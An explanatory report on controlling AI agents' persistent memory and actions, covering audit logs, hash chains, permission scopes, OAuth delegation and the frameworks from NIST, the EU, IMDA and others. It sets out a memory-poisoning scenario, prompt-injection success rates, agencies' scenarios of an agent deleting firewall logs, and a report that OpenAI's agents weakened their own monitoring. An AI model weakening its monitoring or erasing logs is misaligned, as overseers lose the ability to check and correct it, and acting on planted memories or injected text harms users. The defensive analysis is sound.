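# Controls on memory and actions in AI agents: logging, permissions, reversibility and human override

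## What agents store, what they do, and who writes the rules

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act on other systems through tools. For example, a program that looks up trains, buys a ticket and adds the journey to its user's calendar is an agent, while a chatbot that only answers a question about train times is not. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) found no consensus on a definition in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but it identified common features, mainly some independent planning and action over multiple steps towards a goal set by the user.

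Many agents keep information from one session to the next. Four kinds of control apply to what they keep and what they do. Logging produces an audit log, a time-ordered record of events that people can later use to establish what happened and why. Permissions set an agent's permission scope, which is the data, tools and operations it may use, for whom and for how long. Reversal means either rollback, which returns a system or memory store to an earlier saved version, or a compensating action, such as a refund, which offsets a step that can't be undone. Human override is a person's power to refuse, change, interrupt or stop what a system does, for instance at an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person's consent before acting.

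### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can write "your appointment is confirmed" when no appointment exists, because its output isn't connected to a booking system. Ordinary software around the model provides that connection. IMDA first lists the parts that an agent shares with simpler applications: the model; natural-language instructions that set out the system's role and limits; and memory, which is information in short-term or long-term storage that the model can draw on. An agent adds planning, tools (for example, to write to a database or make a payment) and protocols, the standard formats for exchanging messages with tools and other agents. Since May 2026, IMDA has also counted safety components as core parts, namely logging and controls such as access limits and human approvals.

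For example, an assistant might store details from earlier conversations, such as that its user has migraines and prefers morning appointments. It might also be able to read the user's email and book medical visits.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to book the follow-up visit that a clinic has written about. The software combines the instructions, a description of the available tools, the two stored facts and the user's request into one block of text, and passes it to the model. The model outputs a request, in a fixed format, to search the mailbox for the clinic's name. The software checks that the assistant may read mail, runs the search and adds the clinic's message to the text. The model runs again and outputs a query for free slots. The booking system returns Tuesday at 8.30 and Thursday at 3. Because the text includes the preference for mornings, the model next outputs a booking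 for Tuesday, with "migraine" as the reason for the visit. The software submits the booking, which changes the clinic's calendar.

Only the submission is an action in the strict sense, a step by which an agent changes something outside itself, but the other steps matter too. The agent took "morning" and "migraine" from storage, not from anything the user typed that day, and "migraine", a fact about the user's health, has now gone to another organisation. The mailbox search changed nothing, but it brought outside text into the model's input, and anyone can send the user an email.

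*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in general terms. An agentic system takes in instructions, gathers further context based on them, processes the results, may take an action and returns a response. It can gather context many times before returning anything to the user.

IMDA distinguishes between the action-space and the autonomy of such a system, which together determine how much it can do. Its action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Its autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely a person is involved. The clinic assistant would have a small action-space and high autonomy if it could search calendars however it liked but never write to one. It would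 have a large action-space and low autonomy if it could book anywhere but the user had to confirm every booking. The distinction is harder to use with computer-use agents, whose main tool is a whole computer and browser. Such an agent can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing, so a list of its tools is little help in determining its action-space.

Designers can also give an agent triggers, which are conditions that make it act without waiting for a user to type something. With a suitable trigger, the clinic assistant would start work as soon as the clinic's email arrived, possibly while its user was asleep.

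### What an agent keeps

The context window is the text that a model can process in one run. In the example, it held the instructions, the request, the clinic's email and the list of free slots. When the session ends, the window's contents are lost unless the software has stored some of them.

Persistent memory is information from earlier interactions that a system keeps and can use in later sessions. It includes saved memories and searchable chat history. Saved memories are short statements, such as "has migraines", which the software inserts into later sessions. Searchable chat history consists of old conversations, from which the software retrieves passages that seem relevant to a new request. Deleting the saved memory "has migraines" does not by itself delete the conversation in which the user described the headaches, so a later search may retrieve the fact again. The software may also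 keep derived memories, which are summaries, profiles, inferences or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text for search) computed from earlier material.

Agents also store task lists and credentials, which are not memories in the everyday sense. A task list records open work, such as "clinic has not confirmed; check again on Monday". It may contain no personal details of interest, but it commits the agent to later action. Stored credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent into other services. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by two security specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly give agents their own personal and work credentials. Many agents also carry long-lived keys and tokens, often unprotected in configuration files or logs. A bearer token does not prove who is presenting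 it, so anyone who finds the token for the user's mailbox can read the mail, and the service may detect nothing unusual because the token is valid.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a research survey, uses the term *persistent state* for everything an agent stores, including memory, permissions, credentials, open tasks, audit logs and provenance, which is the record of where a stored item came from, when it was written and how it was transformed. The broad term is useful because these items work together. For example, an assistant can book a visit next month only if it still has the necessary memory, permission and credential.

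### Why one session is too small a unit

Developers usually build and evaluate agents as if each task stood alone. The agent receives a task, uses its tools, returns a result and resets. Ding and colleagues point out that one can then argue that the agent is behaving well if the current prompt is clean and the agent has authority for its current tool calls. This argument fails when the agent keeps state between sessions, because the cause of a bad action may lie in a session that ended months earlier.

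Memory poisoning means planting false information or instructions in a memory store so that they influence later sessions. Suppose the clinic assistant summarises its user's inbox, and one message, from a sender promoting a private clinic, contains the sentence "the patient prefers Northside for all appointments". The assistant saves this as a preference. It has permission to read the mail, and it takes no action outside its own store. Three weeks later the user asks for an appointment, and the assistant books one at Northside. The request is genuine, and the assistant is allowed to use the booking tool. A filter might have caught the sentence when the assistant first read the message, but by the time of the booking the message is no longer in the context window, and the saved entry looks like any other preference.

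Similar problems can arise without an attacker. Ding and colleagues describe a months-old summary that overrides fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher, and a cached credential that still grants access long after the user meant it to expire. The clinic assistant's user may have preferred mornings only because they worked evening shifts, and may have changed jobs since.

Permissions can also become outdated. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that receives broad access at start-up. An intruder takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses. Because the agent still relies on cached authorisation decisions, the intruder reaches account-management functions that should have required a new check for every request. The agent fails in an ordinary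 way, by relying on an approval that was correct when given but no longer is.

Single-session checks are still useful. In another scenario from the same guidance, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. This all happens in one session, so a check within that session could have stopped it. But when state persists between sessions, passing the checks in every session does not establish that the system is safe.

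Something has to replace that inference, and Ding and colleagues propose examining each stored item along six axes. For the entry "prefers morning appointments", they come out roughly as follows:

- Authority: may the entry settle a booking, or only put one slot higher on a list?
- Scope: does it hold for medical visits alone, or for haircuts and job interviews too?
- Mutability: can a newer statement replace it?
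- Provenance: did the user state the preference, or did the software infer it from two early bookings?
- Recoverability: if the entry is wrong, can anyone find and repair the bookings that relied on it?
- Actionability: is it a piece of evidence, a preference or a standing order?

A system could recall the entry perfectly every time and still do badly on all six questions. Most of these questions don't apply to an agent that resets after each task, because it has nothing left to revise, trace or delete.

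Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found that the literature concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it, recovering it or giving it up. They present the collection as a scoped map of the field rather than a census, so the finding indicates the field's emphasis but not a precise ratio. This emphasis is plausible because recall is easier to test than deletion. A question about last month's conversation has a right answer, while a deletion test has to check every summary and profile that drew on the deleted fact.

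### Who writes the rules

Most of the rules and recommendations on the four controls come from eight documents, only one of which is a statute. Several divide duties between the organisation that develops an AI system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

The EU's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies to companies anywhere that place AI systems on the EU market. Its obligations take effect in stages. The law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, those the Act singles out because they could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.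 The delay was partly intended to have technical standards ready before the duties apply. As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements are law, but no company has to meet them yet.

Two general frameworks predate the current wave of agents. In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001. It specifies a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation should have in place, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation conforms to it.

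The other five deal with agents specifically, and all date from December 2025 or later. The Australian Signals Directorate's partners in the May 2026 guidance were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their general advice is that organisations should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A hospital that followed this advice strictly would not run the migraine assistant, because health information is among the most sensitive kinds of personal data.

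IMDA's framework is more encouraging in tone. Its stated purpose is to let organisations adopt agents with greater confidence. Version 1.5 incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) wrote its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* for the country's public service. The DTA calls the addendum best-practice guidance but expects agencies to apply it.

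The remaining two come from outside government. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which builds on NIST's framework, in February 2026. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025.

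| Framework | Issuer and date | Intended audience | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union; in force August 2024, amended July 2026 | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors | Binding law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST; January 2023 | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC; December 2023 | Organisations that provide or use AI systems | Voluntary; certification available |
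| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Six cyber security agencies from five countries; May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Advice |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, version 1.5 | IMDA, Singapore; May 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents, their own or a supplier's | Voluntary |
| Agentic AI addendum | DTA, Australia; June 2026 | Australian Government agencies | Guidance that the DTA expects agencies to apply |
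| Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile | University of California, Berkeley; February 2026 | Developers and deployers of agents | Voluntary |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP; December 2025 | Developers and security teams | Voluntary |

A voluntary document can still have legal effect. A customer can require compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 in a contract, and a court may look to published guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. But that effect comes from the contract or the court, and it varies from case to case.

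### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST has several projects on agents under way, and the main ones were incomplete in early December 2026. The oldest, a set of control overlays (security controls adapted to AI systems), dates from 2025. NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* on 8 January 2026 and *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* on 17 February. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. NIST promised guidelines "in the months ahead" but included none in the announcement.

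The identity project has advanced furthest in public. It started on 5 February with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues at NIST. Identity here means giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, so that a service can tell the agent from its user and an audit log can show which of them did what. Much of the paper consists of questions, such as how to establish least privilege (the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task needs) when nobody can fully predict at deployment what the agent will have to do. According to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. By mid-November NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) had published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. But NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still gave the project's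 status as "soliciting comments", with a draft project description yet to come.

The project's scope matters for the migraine assistant because Booth and colleagues confine it to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation controls both the agent and the systems it reaches. They leave agents that serve individuals or the public to possible later rounds. One reason consumer agents are harder, according to NIST's August post, is that a company on the receiving end has little or no control over the agent's identity and, if the user has shared a password, may be unable to tell the agent from the person. The clinic in the example would be in that position.

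According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in federal usage. An "SI agent" in a recent NIST text is therefore an AI agent. Earlier documents keep the old wording, so a single project can appear under two names.

NIST is planning a set of control overlays for AI systems, including one for single agents and another for systems of several agents. An overlay selects and adapts controls for one type of system from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. NIST released a concept paper for the overlays in August 2025, under the title Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, and renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October 2026. By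 early December, neither agent overlay had appeared on the project page, even as a draft. The only overlay text there was an annotated outline from January, which covers predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast).

An interoperability profile, which would specify how agents from different makers work together, is even more doubtful. Meta Intelligence, a website with no connection to NIST, reported that the first version would come out in the last quarter of 2026. The profile does not appear in NIST's announcement of the initiative or on its pages about the identity project and the overlays.

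In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which are directly relevant to the credentials that agents store. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and the corresponding mitigations, open for comment until 18 December. The taxonomy provides a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides, and the agent overlays would presumably be among the first to use it.

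## Logging: recording what an agent did and what it relied on

An audit log for most ordinary software can be a list of operations and times, because the same program with the same input will usually do the same thing again. An agent's actions are harder to reconstruct because they depend on the temporary text in its context window, and because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. So an agent's log has to record what the agent read as well as what it did.

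### What an entry contains

A log entry first records who made the request. In the clinic example that is the user, but if a trigger started the agent, the entry should identify the trigger and the person who set it. The entry then records which agent acted, using the agent's own identifier. Booth and colleagues also want to link the agent to a particular user.

The entry also needs to record which permission allowed the step and when the software last checked it. In the customer-support scenario, the agent was relying on an approval given at start-up, and an entry that read only "allowed" would have hidden that fault.

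The log needs to record the identifier, version and provenance of every stored memory that the software put into the model's input, and of every memory the agent wrote, changed or deleted. Without the version, an investigator would find the wrong text if the user had since replaced "prefers morning appointments" with "prefers afternoons".

The remaining fields are the tool, the input it received, the result (including any error) and the person who approved the step. Recording that a step needed no approval is also useful, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the approval record is missing. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026), a test of which log fields help AI models diagnose faults, uses a format with most of these fields, plus a link from each event to the one that led to it. The format has no field for permissions or approvals, which matter more for deciding who was responsible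 than for finding a fault.

The log of the clinic booking might look like this. Every entry would also include the user's account, the agent's identifier and a request number.

| Entry | Event | Permission used | Available to the model | Result | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 09:14:02 | User asks for the follow-up visit that the clinic wrote about | None | The request | Task opened | Not needed |
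| 2, 09:14:03 | Memory read | Read saved memories | M7 "prefers morning appointments" (user's statement, 3 March); M12 "has migraines" (summary of a conversation, 18 April) | Both added to the input | Not needed |
| 3, 09:14:05 | Mailbox search for the clinic's name | Read mail | Request, M7, M12 | One message found | Not needed |
| 4, 09:14:08 | Query for free slots | Read clinic's calendar | As above, plus the message | Tuesday 8.30, Thursday 3.00 | Not needed |
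| 5, 09:14:11 | Booking for Tuesday 8.30, reason "migraine" | Create bookings | As above, plus the slots | Confirmed by clinic | Not needed |
| 6, 09:14:12 | Memory write: M31 "follow-up booked, Tuesday 8.30" | Write saved memories | As above, plus the confirmation | Saved | Not needed |

Entries 2 and 5 show that "migraine" went to the clinic, that it was in the assistant's memory before the user typed anything, and that nobody approved sending it. In the Northside case, the corresponding entry would list the memory "prefers Northside for all appointments" with a promotional email as its source. Three weeks after the assistant read that email, checking the source field is probably the quickest way to spot that the memory was poisoned.

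The fourth column can show only which items the software put into the model's input, not which of them changed the output. M7 was in the input when the model chose Tuesday, but the model may have chosen Tuesday because it came before Thursday.

### What the rules ask for

The AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its sale and to monitor it in use. The Act lists actual fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A provider of a high-risk agent has to derive the fields from the purposes, and the article never mentions memory. (Whether an everyday chatbot counts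 as high-risk is a separate matter.)

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* notes that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is ample for the Northside booking, but a false memory from January can still cause a wrong booking in September. By then, a provider that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the entry showing where the memory came from. For agents with persistent memory, it would make more sense to keep the record of a memory's origin for as long as the memory itself.

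Control A.6.2.8 in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation decide in which phases of a system's life to keep event logs, but requires them at least while the system is in use. A certificate therefore gives some assurance that logs exist, but little about what they contain. NIST's SP 800-53 is more specific. In its audit and accountability family, control AU-3 requires each record to show what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. AU-9 protects the records from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and AU-11 lets the organisation set the retention period. None of the six items in AU-3 covers what an agent read before it acted, though an organisation may add fields.

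The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners comes closest to the table above. It recommends unified audit logs of all exchanges between agents, readable records of tool use and its results, a record of what information the agent retrieved, and logs of changes to identities and privileges. It also recommends monitoring interactions with memory.

Criterion AGT.8.1 of the Australian Government's agentic AI addendum requires agencies to continuously monitor individual agents. This monitoring "may include" checking memory for duplication, staleness, leakage, poisoning and unauthorised access, so an agency could satisfy the wording without examining its agents' memory.

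Technical standards may supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that it had reached the final-draft stage, and a standards listing still showed it there in September. The European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, entered its enquiry stage on 28 May and is listed for publication on 30 May 2027. If that date holds, providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will have the European standard about six months before their duties begin.

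Even a complete list of events may not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss failures of delegation and oversight, and so fall short of Article 12's requirements where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. If the clinic assistant had asked for confirmation, an entry reading "approved by user" would show that the user clicked a button, but not whether the word "migraine" was on the screen at the time.

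### Showing that nobody has changed the log

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short number, and a small change to the text gives a different number. In a chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

A toy version can be worked out by hand. Each hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the entry and dividing by 97. Computers store text as numbers, so the last three entries of the booking log can be written as 12 (free slots returned), 45 (booking made) and 30 (memory written). The chain starts from 0.

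- h(1): 7 × 0 + 12 = 12, remainder 12
- h(2): 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, remainder 32
- h(3): 7 × 32 + 30 = 254, remainder 60

An auditor keeps a copy of the last hash, 60. Later someone changes the booking entry from 45 to 46. The auditor recalculates the chain and gets 33 for h(2) and 67 for h(3), so the last hash no longer matches the copy. Deleting the booking entry would give a final hash of 17, which also doesn't match.

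The toy function is too weak for real use. A forger who changed 45 to 46 could also change the last entry from 30 to 23, and the chain would end in 60 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which was designed to make such substitutes infeasible to find. But no function helps if the forger can rewrite the whole log, including its hashes, so the auditor's copy has to be kept where the forger can't reach it. Entries added since the last copy can still be altered.

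A hash chain also can't reveal an event that the software never recorded. If the booking tool has a second route that bypasses the log, the recorded entries still form a valid chain. The chain can't show that an entry is true either. If the assistant picks Northside because of the planted memory but logs "user asked for Northside" as its reason, the chain will preserve that false reason unchanged.

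Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log both their actions and their intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. Intent is harder to verify, because an investigator can compare a logged action with an outside record, such as the clinic's calendar, but there is no outside record of intent. Booth and colleagues also ask about non-repudiation, which means that a party can't credibly deny having done something. A hash chain alone doesn't provide this, because it doesn't show who wrote an entry. Showing who wrote it requires a digital signature made with a key that only the agent or the approving person holds.

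### Separating agents from their logs

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to run in isolated environments with no write access to logs. In their scenario, an agent deletes firewall logs at an insider's request, but a similar request could come from a poisoned memory or a sentence in an email. An agent without write access can't delete the logs, however the request is worded.

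An agent without write access to its log can still have a complete one, because the software between the model and its tools can write the entries. In the clinic example, that software receives each request before it runs, so it can record the booking even if the model doesn't mention it, which would otherwise be the easiest way to leave an event out.

The agencies would hold requests to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved them. A flat ban, though simpler, would block legitimate deletions, such as those made when a retention period ends. Software can't easily distinguish these from attempts to hide what someone did, and a wrongly deleted log may be impossible to recover, so a short delay is the smaller harm. The risk has also arisen in practice. According to ABC News (October 2026), OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had weakened their monitoring.

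An intact log can still be misleading. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then uses the agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Every log entry is accurate and shows a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays detection. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports and system logs against each other. That might help here, but only if at least one of the systems has some information about what the agent should be buying.

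### How often a log leads to the cause

Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether AI models can read the log of a failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined that step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts took about 84 hours to label 184 failures by hand. The best automated scores were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step.

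Those logs contained only the agents' outputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, concluded that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the same failures from such logs. They then recorded 220 failures with full inputs, configurations and tool records. Given these records and the correct answer to the task, their main method identified the responsible component in 65.9% of cases and the exact step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and configurations, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Retrieved memories are part of an agent's input, so this is fairly direct evidence for logging them.

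In longer runs, it is also hard to find the step that caused a failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, in which the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best method found the exact step in 24.1% of them. The comparison used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger one might do better. But when two people labelled the same run, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of pairs. Part of the difficulty is that several steps may reasonably be considered the cause. A company or a court trying to assign blame from such a log would face the same difficulty.

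Much higher scores have come from tests on planted errors. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the wording of log entries. It found the exact step that caused the failure in 90.9% of cases where other researchers had inserted a mistake, and in 27.1% of the natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection. On planted errors in agent frameworks absent from its training, it scored 49.0% overall, about the same as always blaming the last step. The classifier seems to have learned a good deal about how particular systems write their logs, which helps little in investigating an unfamiliar agent.

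Zhu and Pu also planted their faults, which makes sense for comparing log fields. In 216 simulated runs, one component picks a valid but wrong record early on, every later component works correctly on that record, and a final check fails. The Northside booking follows the same pattern. Five AI models read different versions of each log. From metadata alone (event types, statuses, tool names and arguments, and links between events), they detected failures almost perfectly but found the origin at most 0.5% of the time. From the full log, they found it in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. Removing the content of the agents' decisions lowered that rate to zero for every model, and removing the provenance fields lowered it by 19 to 80 percentage points.

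The five models were much less accurate on natural failures, and removing the content again made them worse. On 218 of Chen and colleagues' runs, with long inputs shortened, the models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases when they could see the content, and in none after Zhu and Pu blanked it out. Blanking out content can ease the conflict between keeping logs and erasing personal data, but it removes what an investigator most needs.

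A model that an investigator uses to read a log can also give confident answers that the log doesn't support. Zhu and Pu made pairs of runs that had different origins but looked identical in the visible log, and told models to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed of these logs, Claude Opus 5 named a single origin in 12.5% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time.

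### Long logs and scattered logs

One objection to logging everything is that the logs become unusable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that agents' logs are large, often repetitive and loosely structured, and they recommend storage-efficient methods without naming any. Some evidence suggests that more text makes diagnosis worse. Duan and colleagues tested their system on planted errors. It correctly identified the agent, step and type of error in 77.5% of cases when it judged the type from the one suspicious entry, and in 69.3% when it read the whole log.

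An organisation might shorten its logs by leaving out tool inputs, results and changes of state. In Zhu and Pu's study, the models still found the fault's origin without these records in 81% to 100% of cases, and four of the five did at least as well as with the full log. But these faults all began with a bad decision, so the tool records added little. An auditor of the clinic booking would need the tool's input, because that is where "migraine" appears. Storing repeated material once is a safer way to shorten the log. For example, the assistant's standing instructions may run to many pages and be the same in every session, so each entry can refer to them by their hash.

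Scattered records are harder to deal with. The agencies describe a payment that goes wrong after planning, retrieval and execution agents each make part of the decision and log only that part. A unified log with a shared request number solves this within one organisation, but the clinic booking involves three. The assistant's provider has the table above, the mail service has a record of the search, and the clinic has its calendar. If the request number were sent with the booking, an investigator could match the three records, but only if the clinic's system stored the number and the clinic agreed to share its log.

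### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but that text may not explain the action, because a model can write a plausible reason that had no influence on its choice. The six agencies advise operators to flag discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. This check doesn't detect cases where an action, such as a booking, fits the stated reason but has a different cause.

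Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object more generally that reading a finished transcript can't separate the cause of a failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They call instead for an experiment that restores the agent to a saved state mid-run, changes only the suspected part of its history and lets it continue.

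For the clinic booking, an investigator would restore the state just before entry 5, then run the step many times with M7 and many times without it. If the assistant chooses Tuesday equally often either way, the preference for mornings probably made no difference, even if the logged reasoning mentions it.

Reproducing an agent's run takes more than a log, because the saved state has to be complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states of a simulated environment, with tools that failed at random and a fixed procedure in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the snapshots omitted the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored run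 matched the original.

Exact replay may be impossible when another company hosts the model, in which case the investigator has to compare many repeated runs. The practical gain from re-running has also been small so far. When Chen and colleagues let their method re-run the failed systems to test suspected causes, its accuracy in finding the exact step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

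## Permissions for actions: what an agent may do, for whom and for how long

The clinic assistant's log lists five permissions. Two cover the assistant's own saved memories, which raise separate problems. The other three let it read the user's mail, read the clinic's calendar and create bookings. These three involve other organisations' systems, and each organisation needs a way to check that the assistant is acting for the user and what the user has allowed it to do.

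### How authority passes from a user to an agent

The crudest method is to give the assistant the user's password. The assistant can then do whatever the user can do until the user changes the password, and the mail service can't tell them apart. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for letting one online service use another on a person's behalf, replaces the password with a token that covers less. It works roughly like this:

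1. The assistant's software sends the user to the mail service's own sign-in page, with a request for permission to read mail.
2. The user signs in and agrees. The password goes only to the mail service.
3. The mail service issues an access token, which stands for a statement such as "this software may read this user's mail until 10.00".
4. The software attaches the token to every request, and the mail service checks that the token is genuine, covers the operation and hasn't expired.

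"Read mail" is the token's scope. The user can also revoke the permission early, usually in the mail service's settings.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) explains that OAuth had to let access continue while the user was offline. That suits an agent that starts work when an email arrives at night, but it makes the expiry of an access token less of a limit on the agent than it appears. The agent often also receives a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens. If an access token lasts an hour, someone who steals it can use it for at most an hour, but the agent keeps its access until the refresh token expires or someone cancels it.

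Booth and colleagues are considering OAuth 2.0 and its draft successor, OAuth 2.1, for NIST's identity project. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools, already uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation. Booth and colleagues still ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf.

South and colleagues offer one answer, in which an agent presents three linked tokens. An ID token describes the user, as in a website login. An agent-ID token identifies the particular agent and can describe its abilities and limits. A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when that authority ends and where a service can check whether the user has revoked it. With all three, the clinic could establish that an AI agent was asking, which patient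 it acted for and that the patient had allowed it to make bookings.

OAuth fits less well when agents pass work to one another. Suppose the assistant hands the booking to a scheduling agent, which uses a third agent to reach the clinic. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, notes that OAuth assumes that a person consents at the time and that one client connects directly to one service. The review found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to the user. An OAuth extension called token exchange can record who acted for whom, but Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that it doesn't compute a narrower scope at each step. Zhu and Cai (2026) conclude in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that MCP and Agent2Agent, a protocol for exchanging tasks between agents, help systems work together but don't establish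 trustworthy delegation.

### Three limits on one action

An agent's effective permission (E) depends on what the user may do (U), what the user has granted the agent (G) and what the current task needs (T). The software should allow an operation only if it belongs to all three sets:

E = U ∩ G ∩ T

IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions that they lack themselves. The principle of least privilege further limits the agent to the permissions its task requires.

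For the clinic booking, suppose the clinic offers only one kind of calendar access, which exposes the whole calendar, and the assistant's booking tool works with several clinics. Suppose also that both free slots clash with a dental appointment.

| Operation | User may do it (U) | User granted it (G) | Task needs it (T) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the clinic's message | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
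| Read the rest of the mailbox | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| See the clinic's free slots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| See other patients' appointments | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Book one follow-up visit at the clinic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Book a visit to Northside | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Move the dental appointment | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |

The last row shows the drawback of the rule. The user would probably be happy for the assistant to move the dental appointment, but never gave it permission, so the assistant has to ask or give up.

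The task column is the hardest to fill in, because a person or a system has to derive it from an ordinary sentence. Here the user asked for the visit that a particular clinic had written about, which rules out Northside. When the planted memory took effect three weeks later, the user had asked only for an appointment. Any clinic fits that task, so the intersection would have allowed the Northside booking.

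Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, show the same pattern. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates such attacks, tried them on banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence. The attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the most decisions to the agent, and in 13.9% when the user specified the task fully.

Even a precise list of operations can be too coarse. The row for the follow-up visit allows a booking with "migraine" as the reason. To keep that word out, a rule would have to restrict what the reason field may contain. IMDA describes a payroll agent with permissions this detailed. Before each monthly run at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the caps on expenses and the maximum total of the bank transfer.

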